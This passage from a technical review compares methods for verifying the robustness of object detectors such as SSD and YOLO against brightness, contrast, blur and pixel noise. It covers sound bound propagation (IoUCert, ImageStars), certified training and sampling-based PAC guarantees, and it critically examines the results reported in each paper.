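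In an earlier version of their paper, Elboher and colleagues stressed how their work differed from that of Cohen and colleagues. In the later version, they describe the two projects as independent and complementary, and say that both define the problem similarly.

### Keeping the coordinates together with ImageStars

Chowdhury, Khandelwal and D'Souza took another approach at ICANN 2025, a conference on neural networks. They used set-based reachability, which pushes a whole set of images through the network, and represented the set as an ImageStar. An ImageStar consists of one centre image plus a weighted sum of other images, called basis images. Linear inequalities limit the weights:

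$$\{\, c + a_1 v_1 + \dots + a_m v_m \;:\; C a \le d \,\}$$

For a brightness change, the centre $c$ is the original photograph, and the only basis image, $v_1$, has every pixel equal to 1. The weight $a_1$ runs from $-\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$. A convolutional or linear layer maps one ImageStar exactly to another, because the verifier can apply the layer to the centre and to each basis image separately. When a ReLU's input can have either sign, the verifier must either split the ImageStar into two sets or use an approximation that adds a weight and more inequalities.

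An ImageStar can preserve a dependence between coordinates that separate intervals lose. For example, the box that gets wider and shorter when the image brightens might have width $10 + 2a$ and height $10 - 2a$, with $a$ between −1 and 1. An ImageStar keeps the same $a$ in both expressions, so it excludes the 8 by 8 box that separate intervals allow. The verifier still has to find the lowest IoU over the resulting set, which takes more computation than checking 16 boxes.

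White noise is much more demanding because every pixel needs its own basis image. A grey image of 224 by 224 pixels needs 50,176 basis images, and storing these in full at four bytes per number would take about 10 gigabytes. A verifier can avoid this at the input, where each basis image has only one non-zero pixel, but every convolution spreads that pixel over a larger area.

### The objection that these are toy models

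Brückner and colleagues present IoUCert as the first method to verify realistic anchor-based detectors, which implies that the networks above don't qualify. Liu and colleagues object that earlier detector verification was limited to simplified models or left out steps such as NMS.

The objection is correct, and the earlier studies largely concede it. Cohen and colleagues call their runway network a "toy model" and list NMS and YOLO as future work. Elboher and colleagues limit their work to one object and describe it as a foundation for further research. However, they also describe using "state-of-the-art" verification tools on several detection models and datasets without distinguishing these networks from the detectors that engineers deploy.

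These networks are limited by their accuracy and output format as well as their size. A runway detector with a mean IoU of 0.52 is too inaccurate for use, and certifying every image would not make it more accurate. A network that always outputs exactly one box also cannot report that an image contains no runway, or that it contains two. Proofs about such a network therefore do not cover false alarms on empty images, which a deployed detector has to avoid.

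Small networks are still a fair test of the IoU step. Both IoU methods received identical coordinate intervals, so the rise from 25.0 to 97.2 percent at the lowest noise level is due to the exact bounds alone. The IoU calculation takes four intervals as input regardless of network size, so it needs no more computation for a larger detector.

Those intervals may not stay narrow enough in a larger network. Even with five layers, replacing CROWN with CROWN-IBP reduced the certified share from 97.2 to 8.3 percent. In a detector with dozens of layers, the bounds can widen far more before they reach the box coordinates, and exact IoU bounds cannot undo that widening.

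## Sound verification of SSD, YOLOv2 and YOLOv3

Brückner and colleagues tested IoUCert on four detectors with anchor boxes, and it reached a verdict on almost every image. However, they tested only changes in brightness, contrast and motion blur, which are much easier to verify than independent noise on every pixel.

### The four detectors

| Detector | Images | Input size | Parameters | Candidate boxes | Average precision at IoU 0.5 |
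|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | LARD runways | 128 × 128 | 11.3 million | not stated | not stated |
| Simplified YOLOv2-tiny | PASCAL VOC | 52 × 52 | not stated | 845 | not stated |
| YOLOv3-tiny | LARD runways | 64 × 64 | 8.7 million | 60 | 86.6% |
| YOLOv3-tiny | LARD runways | 128 × 128 | 8.7 million | 240 | 98.8% |

The box counts for YOLOv3-tiny follow from its two grids, which at 64 pixels have 4 by 4 and 2 by 2 cells, with three anchors per cell. Many LARD photographs show the runway from far away, so for the 64-pixel model Brückner and colleagues cropped the images so that the runway measured at least 10 pixels.

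They verified each detector on 50 single-object images, chosen at random from those it detected correctly without perturbation. The results below are therefore shares of correctly detected images, not of all images. The class condition is trivial for the runway detectors, which have only one class. Only the YOLOv2 model has more than one.

Brückner and colleagues call these models realistic and criticize earlier work for its heavily simplified backbones, but their YOLOv2 model has the same limitation. It comes from the verifier competition, and *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* describes its backbone as much smaller than the original. Its input has 64 times fewer pixels than the standard 416 by 416. Its training included adversarial examples and an $\ell_1$ penalty, which usually keeps weights small and so makes a network easier to verify.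 The SSD and YOLOv3-tiny models are better evidence that the method works on detectors designed for practical use, although YOLOv3-tiny is itself a reduced version of YOLOv3, with two grids instead of three.

### Verdicts and running times

All runs used one NVIDIA RTX 5090 graphics card with 32 GB of memory and a 16-core processor. The time limit, which the paper states for the motion blur runs, was 30 minutes per image. For brightness, the number of images proved robust out of 50 and the mean time per image were:

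| Brightness limit | SSD | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3, 64 × 64 | YOLOv3, 128 × 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 48 (29 s) | 50 (4 s) | 50 (3 s) | 50 (10 s) |
| 0.05 | 45 (405 s) | 50 (13 s) | 50 (10 s) | 50 (108 s) |
| 0.1 | 40 (731 s) | 47 (24 s) | 50 (20 s) | 50 (191 s) |
| 0.3 | 9 (458 s) | 28 (39 s) | 50 (56 s) | 42 (381 s) |
| 0.5 | 0 (222 s) | 4 (10 s) | 47 (90 s) | 40 (593 s) |
| 1.0 | 0 (6 s) | 0 (1 s) | 28 (104 s) | 12 (304 s) |

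The remaining images were "not robust", except for three SSD images at a limit of 0.5, which timed out. These were the only timeouts in 5,600 queries on these four models, counting every perturbation for which Brückner and colleagues list verdicts. By comparison, Elboher and colleagues' complete method left about 40 percent of its queries undecided on much smaller networks, although with a shorter time limit and mostly on a harder kind of perturbation.

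Verification takes longest at intermediate limits. For SSD at 0.1, IoUCert proved 40 images robust and 10 not robust, taking an average of 731 seconds per image. At 1.0, it found a failure on every image within seconds.

The results for contrast are similar but better at most limits:

| Contrast limit | SSD | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3, 64 × 64 | YOLOv3, 128 × 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 42 (359 s) | 50 (9 s) | 50 (16 s) | 50 (168 s) |
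| 0.3 | 30 (886 s) | 48 (33 s) | 50 (39 s) | 43 (350 s) |
| 0.5 | 14 (743 s) | 36 (36 s) | 49 (59 s) | 40 (429 s) |
| 0.8 | 0 (4 s) | 0 (3 s) | 49 (115 s) | 35 (571 s) |
| 1.0 | 0 (4 s) | 0 (2 s) | 0 (44 s) | 0 (136 s) |

Brückner and colleagues tested motion blur only on the YOLOv3 models, with a blur kernel five pixels wide and four blur directions. Even at the highest limit of 1.0, at least 43 of 50 images were robust in every direction.

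With 50 images, these counts are only rough estimates of how often a detector is robust. Even if a detector is proved robust on all 50, its true rate among correctly detected images could be 94 percent.

Brückner and colleagues observe that the 128-pixel YOLOv3 model is much more accurate than the 64-pixel one but more vulnerable to perturbations. Resolution may not be the cause, because they also trained the 128-pixel model for 2,000 epochs instead of 400 and with a tenth of the weight decay, which penalizes large weights. The choice of test images also favours the less accurate model. If it fails on the difficult photographs, they are excluded from its sample of 50, whereas the more accurate model can be tested on them because it predicts them correctly.

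For YOLOv2, the paper is inconsistent about what IoUCert returns when the boxes that could score highest differ in class. The result is "unknown" according to the text, but "not robust" in the pseudocode. The text is right, because loose bounds can let a wrong-class box into the comparison even if it never scores highest. If the program followed the pseudocode, some of the reported "not robust" verdicts could be false. The "robust" counts would still be valid, since both versions require every candidate to have the right class.

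### What the perturbation limits mean

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a brightness limit of 0.1 is about 26 grey levels out of 255, more than twelve times the largest brightness change in Cohen and colleagues' runway experiments.

The results at the highest limits are harder to interpret. IoUCert proves the 64-pixel YOLOv3 model robust on 28 of 50 images at a darkening limit of 1.0, even though darkening an image by 1.0 would make every pixel black and leave no runway to detect. The perturbation set probably doesn't clip pixel values to the valid range. Subtracting 1.0 from every pixel then produces negative values but preserves all differences between pixels, so the network can still detect the runway. The paper doesn't define the scale of the limit, so a different scale is also possible.

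Without clipping, the proofs at high limits cover many inputs that no camera can produce, but not real photographs in which bright areas saturate to white. If a camera brightens a scene by 0.3, a runway marking at 0.9 and concrete at 0.7 both become 1.0, and the marking disappears. Without clipping, they become 1.2 and 1.0 and remain distinct. Proofs at smaller limits are less affected because fewer pixels reach the ends of the range.

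The contrast results are easier to explain. If contrast multiplies the pixel values by a factor between $1 - \varepsilon$ and $1 + \varepsilon$, the set at $\varepsilon = 1$ includes a uniform image, so the detectors should fail. All four fail on all 50 images at this value.

### Average pooling instead of max pooling

Detectors use pooling layers to shrink the feature grid. Max pooling takes the largest value in each window, and average pooling takes the mean. Suppose a window contains two features, and a brightness change $\delta$ moves them in opposite directions, to $0.5 + \delta$ and $0.5 - \delta$. Their average is 0.5 for every $\delta$, and linear bound propagation computes this without loss. Their maximum is $0.5 + |\delta|$, which has a kink at zero, so the verifier has to enclose it between straight lines or split the problem.

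To measure the effect of replacing max pooling in their SSD and YOLOv3 models, Brückner and colleagues also trained a 64-pixel YOLOv3-tiny that kept it:

| Perturbation | Average pooling: robust | Timeouts | Mean time | Max pooling: robust | Timeouts | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness 0.1 | 50 | 0 | 20 s | 41 | 9 | 970 s |
| Brightness 0.3 | 50 | 0 | 56 s | 15 | 33 | 1,602 s |
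| Contrast 0.3 | 50 | 0 | 39 s | 6 | 44 | 1,751 s |
| Motion blur 0.3 (0°) | 50 | 0 | 17 s | 50 | 0 | 347 s |

The max-pooling model may be just as robust on the images where verification timed out. IoUCert found only two counterexamples among the 50 images at a brightness limit of 0.3.

The model with average pooling was slightly less accurate than the one with max pooling. Its average precision at an IoU of 0.5 was 86.6 percent, compared with 86.9 percent. Averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, it was 40.9 percent, compared with 41.7 percent. Brückner and colleagues tuned the two models separately and trained the max-pooling one for twice as many epochs, so part of the difference may come from training.

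They made this comparison only at 64 by 64 pixels. For SSD, they write in the main text that the changes only mildly reduced precision and refer to the appendix, but the appendix gives no precision for SSD. They also did not test whether average pooling reduces accuracy more on a dataset with many classes, where a strong response from one small feature may matter more.

An engineer also has to apply the change before training. A proof about the average-pooling model doesn't transfer to an existing detector with max pooling, even if the two are equally accurate.

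### Tighter bounds for LeakyReLU

The YOLOv3 models use LeakyReLU as their activation function. Where ReLU outputs zero for negative inputs, LeakyReLU outputs the input multiplied by a small slope $a$, so that

$$\mathrm{LeakyReLU}(x) = \max(ax, x), \qquad 0 \le a \le 1.$$

If the input lies between $l$ and $u$ with $l < 0 < u$, the function bends upwards inside the range. The best upper line joins its two end points, $(l, al)$ and $(u, u)$. Any line $\lambda x$ with $\lambda$ between $a$ and 1 is a valid lower bound. Brückner and colleagues choose the slope by a simple rule:

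$$\lambda = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } u < |l|, \\ 1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The rule minimizes the area between the function and the lower line. That area consists of one triangle on each side of zero:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}l^2(\lambda - a) + \tfrac{1}{2}u^2(1 - \lambda).$$

Raising $\lambda$ enlarges the left triangle in proportion to $l^2$ and shrinks the right one in proportion to $u^2$. The largest slope is therefore best when the positive part of the range is longer, and the smallest is best when the negative part is longer.

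In the paper's example, $a = 0.1$ and the input lies between −2 and 5. An earlier method for LeakyReLU always set $\lambda = a$, which leaves an area of 15.75 between the upper and lower lines. The rule gives $\lambda = 1$ because 5 is greater than |−2|, which reduces the area by 60 percent, to 6.3.

This rule extends a standard choice for ReLU, which is the case $a = 0$. Minimizing the area at each neuron doesn't guarantee the tightest bound on the final output, because errors in some neurons can affect the property more than errors in others. Brückner and colleagues also let gradient descent adjust the slopes afterwards. They report no run without the rule, so its effect on the YOLOv3 verdicts is unknown.

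### Why brightness is easier to verify than noise

A brightness change shifts every pixel by the same amount, so its perturbation set is a line segment in image space, however many pixels the image has. A contrast change also depends on one number, and so does a fixed motion blur if the perturbation limit controls how much of the blurred image is mixed into the original.

Branch and bound works well on a line segment because cutting it into short pieces makes the bounds on each piece tight. The appendix of *IoUCert* lists 2,027 branches for SSD at a brightness limit of 0.1. This appears to be the total for all 50 images, since the easiest setting lists exactly 50 branches and a depth of zero. That would average about 41 branches per image, or only about 21 final pieces if every split cuts the brightness range in two.

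At a limit of 0.01, the total is 66 branches with a combined depth of 8, so at least 42 of the 50 images needed no split. For these small brightness changes, a single pass through an 11-million-parameter SSD gave tight enough bounds.

Independent noise has far more degrees of freedom for the verifier to cover. A 128 by 128 colour image has 49,152 pixel values, each with its own range. Halving every range just once would produce $2^{49{,}152}$ parts, so splitting the input is infeasible. The verifier can split on neurons instead, but a detector also has a great many neurons, and each split settles the state of only one.

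Noise is also a more severe test of the detector itself. With the same limit, the noise set contains every unclipped brightness change and many more perturbations, including patterns designed to cancel the features of a runway. A detector that is robust to a brightness change of 0.1 may fail under noise a hundredth as strong. Robust counts under noise would therefore probably be low because of real failures as well as loose bounds.

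*IoUCert* reports no result for per-pixel noise in its main text or appendices. The method permits such a test, because the IoU step accepts output intervals from any perturbation set. The missing experiment matters for the claim that the method scales, since most runway proofs for Cohen and colleagues' five-layer network already failed with noise of a fifth of a grey level.

The proofs also treat each perturbation separately, so a detector that passes for brightness and for motion blur may still fail on a photograph that is both darker and blurred. Branch and bound should be able to handle a set with two parameters. If each parameter needed about 21 pieces, the combined set would need about 440. Verifying SSD would then take far longer than its average of 731 seconds, but verifying the smaller models could be practical.

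### Why tighter IoU bounds saved little time

To test their exact IoU bounds, Brückner and colleagues also ran IoUCert with the looser corner-interval method of Cohen and colleagues. They recorded about 54,000 IoU intervals on SSD at a brightness limit of 0.02. On average, the new intervals were between 51 and 65 percent narrower, depending on how wide the old ones were. The complete verification runs hardly changed:

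| SSD setting | New bounds: time | Branches | Old bounds: time | Branches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness 0.02 | 114 s | 370 | 114 s | 378 |
| Brightness 0.05 | 405 s | 1,192 | 390 s | 1,236 |
| Brightness 0.1 | 731 s | 2,027 | 739 s | 2,103 |
| Contrast 0.3 | 886 s | 2,324 | 888 s | 2,362 |

Brückner and colleagues explain this with a simple cost model. Let $n$ be the number of branches with the old bounds, $s$ the number that the new bounds avoid, and $\Delta c$ the extra time the new bounds take in each branch. If $c$ is the full time per branch with the new bounds, including the pass through the network, the time saved is

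$$\Delta t = s\,c - n\,\Delta c.$$

The first term is the time saved by avoiding branches, and the second is the extra work in the remaining branches. For brightness 0.05, the new bounds avoid 44 of 1,236 branches. At about 17 seconds per branch, this should save roughly 750 seconds over 50 images, but the runs took about 750 seconds longer. To account for both amounts, the extra work would have to take about 1.2 seconds per branch. The same calculation for brightness 0.1 gives less than half a second. Since the IoU calculation is the same in both settings, some of the difference in time may be variation between runs.

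The more important number, $s$, is small. The new bounds usually reduced SSD's branch count by less than 4 percent and never by more than 14 percent. They never reduced YOLOv2's branch count by more than 2 percent.

That seems to contradict another result in the paper. Brückner and colleagues report that at brightness 0.02, the tighter bounds avoided more than 95 percent of branches for old intervals wider than 0.5. Yet the complete runs at that brightness only went from 378 branches to 370. The results probably differ because the tightness measurement includes every predicted box, while a verdict depends only on the boxes that could score highest.

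A box beside the runway might have an IoU between 0 and 0.55 under the old bounds and between 0 and 0.25 under the new ones. At a threshold of 0.5, the old interval is inconclusive, while the new one proves the box is wrong. But if the box never scores highest, the verifier can ignore it in both cases. Any interval between 0 and 1 that is wider than 0.5 contains the threshold, which would also explain why the share of avoided branches jumps from 0.14 percent to 99.66 percent once the old intervals exceed that width.

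Brückner and colleagues conclude that verification works with either bounding method, so the tighter IoU bounds contributed little to the advance from one-box networks to SSD and YOLO. That advance depends more on handling anchor offsets and candidate boxes, replacing max pooling, and using a perturbation set that branch and bound can divide easily.

### Training a detector to be certified against noise

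*Towards Certified Object Detectors* (Nirala and Sarkar, ICIP 2025) addresses per-pixel noise. According to *LipSSD* (Lébé, Prudent and colleagues, 2026), Nirala and Sarkar used interval bound propagation (IBP) to train and certify a modified YOLOv2 runway detector on 128 by 128 pixel crops from LARD. Every pixel value could change independently up to a fixed limit.

Plain IBP certified no images in Cohen and colleagues' experiments. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) gives the rule that explains why. For a linear layer with weights $W$ and inputs within $\varepsilon$ of $x_0$, the output interval is centred at $Wx_0$ and extends $|W|\varepsilon$ on each side, where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. Each neuron therefore multiplies the interval's width by the sum of its absolute weights. Over ten layers, the interval can grow by a factor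 of $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ if that sum is 3 in each layer, but only by a factor of about 6 if it is 1.2. ReLU layers never widen an interval.

Certified training limits how much the intervals grow by changing the network instead of the verifier. Each training step computes IBP bounds for the current weights, then calculates the loss for the worst outputs within those bounds. Reducing this loss pushes the network towards weights that give both correct predictions and narrow intervals. *Scalable Verified Training for Provably Robust Image Classification* (Gowal, 2019) reports that fast bounding methods can run inside the training loop and produce networks that are easier to verify. This training usually lowers accuracy on unperturbed images because it constrains the weights more.

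Brückner and colleagues describe Nirala and Sarkar's verifier as "branch-free IBP" evaluated on toy models, and say that earlier verifiers lack support for anchor-based structures, coordinate transformations and prediction heads at several scales. The "toy" label is doubtful for image size, because Nirala and Sarkar's images are as large as any that Brückner and colleagues used and have about six times as many pixels as those of IoUCert's YOLOv2 model. Predicting at only one scale isn't specific to Nirala and Sarkar's work either, because YOLOv2 also has only one grid.

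Whether the objection about anchors applies depends on what Nirala and Sarkar modified. An ordinary YOLOv2 has anchor boxes and an exponential in its size formula, and a version without them would be closer to the one-box networks. Neither Lébé and colleagues nor Brückner and colleagues give the model's parameter count, its noise limit or the share of images certified. The work therefore shows that certified training can be applied to a YOLO-style runway detector, but not how much noise the trained detector withstands.

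In July 2026, Lébé and colleagues judged that formal verification was not yet applicable to large detection models and datasets, although they did not discuss IoUCert. Their approach limits how much noise can change a detector's output. They rebuild most layers of an SSD so that these layers cannot increase the Euclidean distance between two inputs. One overlapping max-pooling layer can still increase it by a factor of up to 3. Multiplying the factors for all layers bounds how far the class scores can move, without branch and bound.

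This is not yet a proof about detection, because the layers that predict the box offsets have no such limit. Lébé and colleagues therefore test the detector with attacks and provide no certificates. They also tried the approach on FCOS, an anchor-free detector, using LARD runways and noise with a Euclidean norm of at most 1. An attack on the class scores reduced the ordinary detector's average precision from 96.5 to 16.0 percent and the constrained version's from 88.8 to 67.1 percent. An attack on the box positions did more damage, reducing the constrained version's average precision to 37.4 percent. A stronger attack could reduce these figures further.

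## Sampling-based guarantees for full-size YOLO models

The YOLOv3 models that IoUCert verifies take images of at most 128 by 128 pixels. Full-size YOLO models usually take 640 by 640 pixels, 25 times as many, and have more layers. Liu and colleagues handle unmodified full-size models, including versions of YOLOv3, YOLOv5, YOLOv8 and YOLO11. They estimate the range of the network's outputs from random samples instead of computing sound bounds. This gives a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee, which allows a small share of the perturbed images to fail.

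### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee concerns one object in one image. Let $C$ be the perturbation set, with a probability distribution over it, and let $\tau$ be the required IoU. Definition 1 in Liu and colleagues' paper calls the detector PAC-safe if, with confidence at least $1 - \beta$,

$$P_{x \sim C}\big(\text{the final list has a box of the right class with IoU} \ge \tau\big) \ge 1 - \alpha.$$

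The small number $\alpha$ is the largest share of random perturbed images in which the detector may lose the object. A second small number, $\beta$, limits the chance that an unlucky sample leads the program to certify a detector that fails more often than that.

With the allowed miss rate and the chance of a false certificate both set to 2 percent, a certified detector could still miss the object on one random image in 50. If a camera filmed an unchanging scene at 30 frames per second and its noise followed the assumed distribution, that would allow 36 missed frames per minute. The 98 percent confidence applies to each certificate separately, so about 10 false certificates in a test on 527 objects would be compatible with it.

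### Enclosing the outputs

The first part of the method finds a range for every output number, as bound propagation does, but only by running the network:

1. Draw $N_1$ perturbed images and record the largest change in each output, compared with its value on the original image. These changes form a vector $v$.
2. Draw $N_2$ new perturbed images and divide each output change by the corresponding entry of $v$. The largest ratio over all images and outputs is a single number $c_1$.
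3. Let each output vary by up to $c_1$ times its entry in $v$. These ranges form the region $Z$.

Suppose a predicted box has a score of 0.80 and a width of 50 pixels. In the first sample, the score changes by at most 0.02 and the width by at most 1.5 pixels. In the second sample, the width changes by up to 1.65 pixels, which is 1.1 times its maximum in the first sample, and no other output has a larger ratio. Then $c_1 = 1.1$, so the score may vary by up to 0.022 and the width by up to 1.65 pixels.

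Proposition 1 gives the number of samples that the second step needs. If

$$N_2 \ge \frac{2\ln(1/\beta)}{\alpha} + 2 + \frac{2\ln(2/\alpha)}{\alpha},$$

then with probability at least $1 - \beta$, the region $Z$ contains the network's output for at least a share $1 - \alpha$ of the perturbed images. For $\alpha = \beta = 0.0099$, the three terms are about 932, 2 and 1,072, so the bound requires 2,007 samples. Liu and colleagues use 5,000.

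The bound doesn't depend on the number of outputs, because the second sample determines only $c_1$. Perturbed images can be ranked by their largest ratio. If at least one sampled image is in the top 0.99 percent, $c_1$ is large enough for every image outside that group. The chance that all $N_2$ samples miss the group is $(1 - 0.0099)^{N_2}$, which is below 0.0099 with 464 samples. At the same confidence, 5,000 samples would limit the share outside the region to about 0.09 percent.

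The first sample has no minimum size. A poor $v$ leaves the guarantee intact but makes the region wider than necessary, because the output with the worst ratio widens the bounds on all the others. Liu and colleagues therefore use 30,000 images for the first step.

### Removing outputs that the network does not produce

The second part of the method checks NMS over the region $Z$ by looking for a safe box. If it finds none, it picks an output $y$ in $Z$ for which detection fails and estimates whether the network can produce $y$.

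The distance from $y$ to the nearest sampled output is a poor guide. In a space with so many dimensions, even two outputs that the network does produce are usually far apart. Liu and colleagues therefore compare the nearest distance with the farthest. For 3,000 sampled outputs, they measure the nearest distance $B'$ and the farthest distance $A'$ to ten other sampled outputs, and set $C$ to the largest value of $B'/(A' - B')$. (This $C$ is a number, not the perturbation set.) They then measure the nearest and farthest distances, $B$ and $A$, from the suspicious output to 2,000 new samples, and remove a ball of radius

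$$d = \max\left\{\frac{B - C(A - B)}{1 + 2C},\; 0\right\}.$$

Suppose $B' = 8$ and $A' = 12$ give the largest ratio, so $C = 2$. If the suspicious output also has distances of 8 and 12, then $d = 0$ and the program removes nothing. If its distances are 30 and 33, it lies to one side of the sampled outputs, and $d = (30 - 6)/5 = 4.8$.

The appendix also allows a ball over only some of the outputs, such as those of a single box. An implementation must then measure the distance on those outputs alone, because the distance over all outputs can be much larger, and using it as the radius could remove outputs the network produces.

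Each removal can cut away up to a share $\alpha$ of the real outputs, and its estimate fails with a probability of at most $\beta$ plus a small term. Theorem 2 adds up these errors. After one removal, with $\alpha = \beta = 0.0099$, the guaranteed share is $1 - 2 \times 0.0099 = 0.9802$. The confidence is

$$1 - 2 \times 0.0099 - 2 \times 0.995^{2000} \approx 0.9801.$$

The last term is only 0.00009, but with $\alpha = \beta = 0.01$ it would lower the confidence to just below 98 percent. The procedure uses $30{,}000 + 5{,}000 + 2{,}000 = 37{,}000$ samples. Estimating $C$ takes another 33,000 outputs, but the program can reuse those from the first part because the theorem adds the error probabilities, which doesn't require independent samples.

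A second removal would lower the share and the confidence by another percentage point each. Liu and colleagues stop after one removal because they found that it brings most of the improvement.

### Results on eight models

Liu and colleagues tested a medium and a large version of each YOLO generation on 100 random images from COCO, a standard dataset of everyday photographs. The images contain 527 objects. They added independent, uniformly distributed noise of at most one or two grey levels (1/255 or 2/255) to every pixel value. The detectors used a score threshold of 0.25 and an overlap limit of 0.45 for NMS.

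To check the verdicts, Liu and colleagues ran each detector on a million more random perturbations per object and counted an object as robust if the detector found it every time. The true positive rate is the share of these robust objects that the method certifies, and the false positive rate is the share of the other objects that it certifies. The rates below are for a required IoU of 0.5, with the lower noise level first.

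| Model | Mean time at 1/255 | Robust objects at 1/255 | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 108.5 s | 374 | 95.7% / 85.8% | 1.3% / 0.0% |
| YOLOv3-SPP | 109.0 s | 364 | 95.6% / 87.4% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
| YOLOv5m | 43.6 s | 354 | 96.0% / 92.4% | 2.9% / 0.5% |
| YOLOv5x | 131.5 s | 387 | 94.8% / 90.6% | 0.7% / 0.6% |
| YOLOv8m | 50.7 s | 376 | 97.3% / 93.9% | 2.6% / 2.4% |
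| YOLOv8x | 132.3 s | 385 | 95.1% / 89.7% | 0.0% / 0.6% |
| YOLO11m | 59.1 s | 363 | 95.0% / 93.1% | 3.0% / 1.1% |
| YOLO11x | 147.2 s | 390 | 94.9% / 85.2% | 2.9% / 1.4% |

The times were measured on a server with eight 32 GB NVIDIA V100 graphics cards, 40 processors and 503 GB of memory. They are probably averages per object, since the accompanying plot shows seconds against the number of verified boxes. If so, checking all 527 objects with YOLO11x took more than 21 hours.

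For YOLO11x, the method certified about 374 of the 527 objects under noise of one grey level and 325 under noise of two. The detector probably missed many of the others even without noise. Doubling the noise reduced the number of robust objects by only 8 to 17, depending on the model, so noise doesn't seem to explain most of the roughly 150 failures at one grey level. The low false positive rates are therefore less impressive than they look, because an object that the detector misses on the original photograph is easy to reject.

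A false positive doesn't violate the guarantee either, because one failure in a million perturbations is enough to class an object as not robust, while the certificate allows up to 20,000 failures. Testing the guarantee would require the number of failures for each certified object, which Liu and colleagues don't report.

They also tested YOLO11x on 40 photographs from their own autonomous vehicles, with noise of one third and two thirds of a grey level. Verification took 32 seconds on average, and every certified object survived the random perturbations. In another experiment, they checked ten COCO images for false appearances, meaning boxes that match no real object. The method certified 92 percent of the robust cases under uniform and Gaussian noise and 86 percent under salt-and-pepper noise, which changes a few pixels by the full amount. With so few images, each percentage may be based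 on only about a dozen cases.

The method needs only the network's outputs, so it is unaffected by the attention layers and anchor-free heads that current sound verifiers cannot handle. Detectors without NMS should be even easier to verify. *YOLO26* (2026) describes a YOLO model trained to match each object with one prediction, which removes the NMS step. If such a detector returns every box above the score threshold, no box can suppress another, and the verifier only has to find one box that always has the right class, a high enough score and enough overlap.

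### A direct test needs fewer samples

Liu and colleagues stress that their method needs fewer samples than a general theorem about convex problems with randomly sampled constraints, which would require about 11.6 million for the same guarantee. As a weaker baseline, they ran the theorem's approach with a million samples, which took 445 to 618 seconds per model at one grey level and supports only an 86 percent guarantee.

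However, the figure of 11.6 million samples comes from using the theorem to bound 25,200 IoUs separately, one for each box the network predicts. Definition 1 depends only on the best IoU in each image's final list. Applying the same theorem to that value alone requires 854 samples.

Testing can give an even stronger guarantee. Suppose an engineer runs the complete detector, including NMS, on 194 random perturbed images and accepts it only if it finds the object every time. If more than 2 percent of the perturbed images caused a failure, the chance of 194 successes in a row would be less than $0.98^{194} \approx 0.0199$. The test therefore gives the same guarantee, with 98 percent confidence, that the detector succeeds on at least 98 percent of perturbed images. With 37,000 successes in a row, the engineer could claim, at the same confidence, that the detector fails on at most about one perturbed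 image in 9,500.

By this measure, the million perturbations used to check the certificates are stronger evidence than the certificates themselves. If none of them causes a failure for an object, that object's failure rate is below four in a million, again at 98 percent confidence.

One advantage of the region $Z$ over a direct test is that it can be reused. An engineer can change the required IoU, the score threshold or the property, repeat the NMS analysis, and rely on the same 99 percent of perturbed images. Each new direct test on the same sample adds another chance of a false pass. But checking the property in Definition 1 requires neither the region nor the NMS analysis.

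### What random noise misses

A PAC guarantee limits how many perturbed images fail, but not how badly the detector can fail on the worst one. The gap between typical and worst-case noise can be very large in high dimensions. A 640 by 640 colour image has 1,228,800 pixel values. Suppose a score depends linearly on all of them, with weights of equal size, and the worst noise pattern lowers it from 0.80 to 0.20. That pattern changes every pixel value by the maximum amount in the harmful direction. In random noise, most of the changes cancel, and the standard deviation of the score is $0.60/1920 \approx 0.0003$. All 37,000 samples would almost certainly give scores between 0.798 and 0.802, so the program would certify the object even though an attacker could make the detector miss it.

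Real detectors aren't linear, but the experiments suggest the same conclusion. Across all models and both noise levels, the false positive rates correspond to about 32 of roughly 5,500 certified objects. For each one, random noise alone produced an IoU below 0.5, although the certified lower bound was above 0.5.

A deliberate attack probably does this far more often. Liu and colleagues ran projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes the pixels step by step in whichever direction most reduces the overlap. For a required IoU of 0.5, they report an average absolute difference of 0.42 to 0.53 between their IoU bounds and the IoU after the attack. This difference is 0.04 to 0.12 smaller than the baseline's for all eight models at both noise levels.

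Liu and colleagues take a smaller difference between the bound and the attack's result to mean a tighter bound. That is true only if the bound is the lower of the two, which an absolute difference doesn't show. Suppose the average covers only objects certified at the required IoU. At a requirement of 0.7, each bound is above 0.7, so an attack result above its bound could differ from it by at most 0.3. The reported average difference for YOLO11x at one grey level is 0.45, so at least some attack results would have to be below their bounds.

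If the average covers all 527 objects, the evidence is less direct but still strong. For YOLO11x at one grey level and a requirement of 0.5, only about 24 objects could then differ by more than 0.5, assuming the attack is at least as effective as random noise: the four false positives and 20 robust objects that the method didn't certify. The average could not exceed 0.52, and the reported value is 0.49. An average that close to the limit would require nearly every certified object to have a bound just above 0.5 and an almost perfect IoU under attack. It is much more likely that the attack destroys many detections with high certified bounds.

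Random noise also leaves out most everyday changes. It typically shifts the average brightness of a 640 by 640 image by 1/1920 of the noise limit, so these certificates provide no evidence about an image that is one grey level brighter throughout. The method accepts any distribution, so an engineer who cares about brightness can sample random brightness changes instead. Those samples would cover the range densely, although the detector could still fail in a narrow band of brightness values.

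### The dispute over the word "certificate"

Brückner and colleagues acknowledge that this method scales to larger networks but criticize its "unsound robustness certificates, even for small models". They make this criticism in their related work section and give no example. Liu and colleagues argue that sound verification is infeasible at this scale and that sampling is currently the most practical option. They estimate that even basic bound propagation could need more than 5,000 GB of memory.

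The two groups certify different things:

| | IoUCert | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Failures allowed | none in the perturbation set | up to 2% of random perturbed images, at 98% confidence |
| Perturbations tested | brightness, contrast, motion blur | independent noise on each pixel |
| Largest input | 128 × 128 | 640 × 640 |
| Output checked | highest-scoring box | list after NMS |

Brückner and colleagues are right by the usual definition of a sound verifier, and the 32 false positives are unsound verdicts. But those certificates are not false as PAC statements. Liu and colleagues state that their guarantees aren't deterministic and that they target sensor noise, not worst-case attacks. They argue that a network robust with high probability under such noise is acceptable for deployment, and that demanding complete robustness often makes a network much less accurate.

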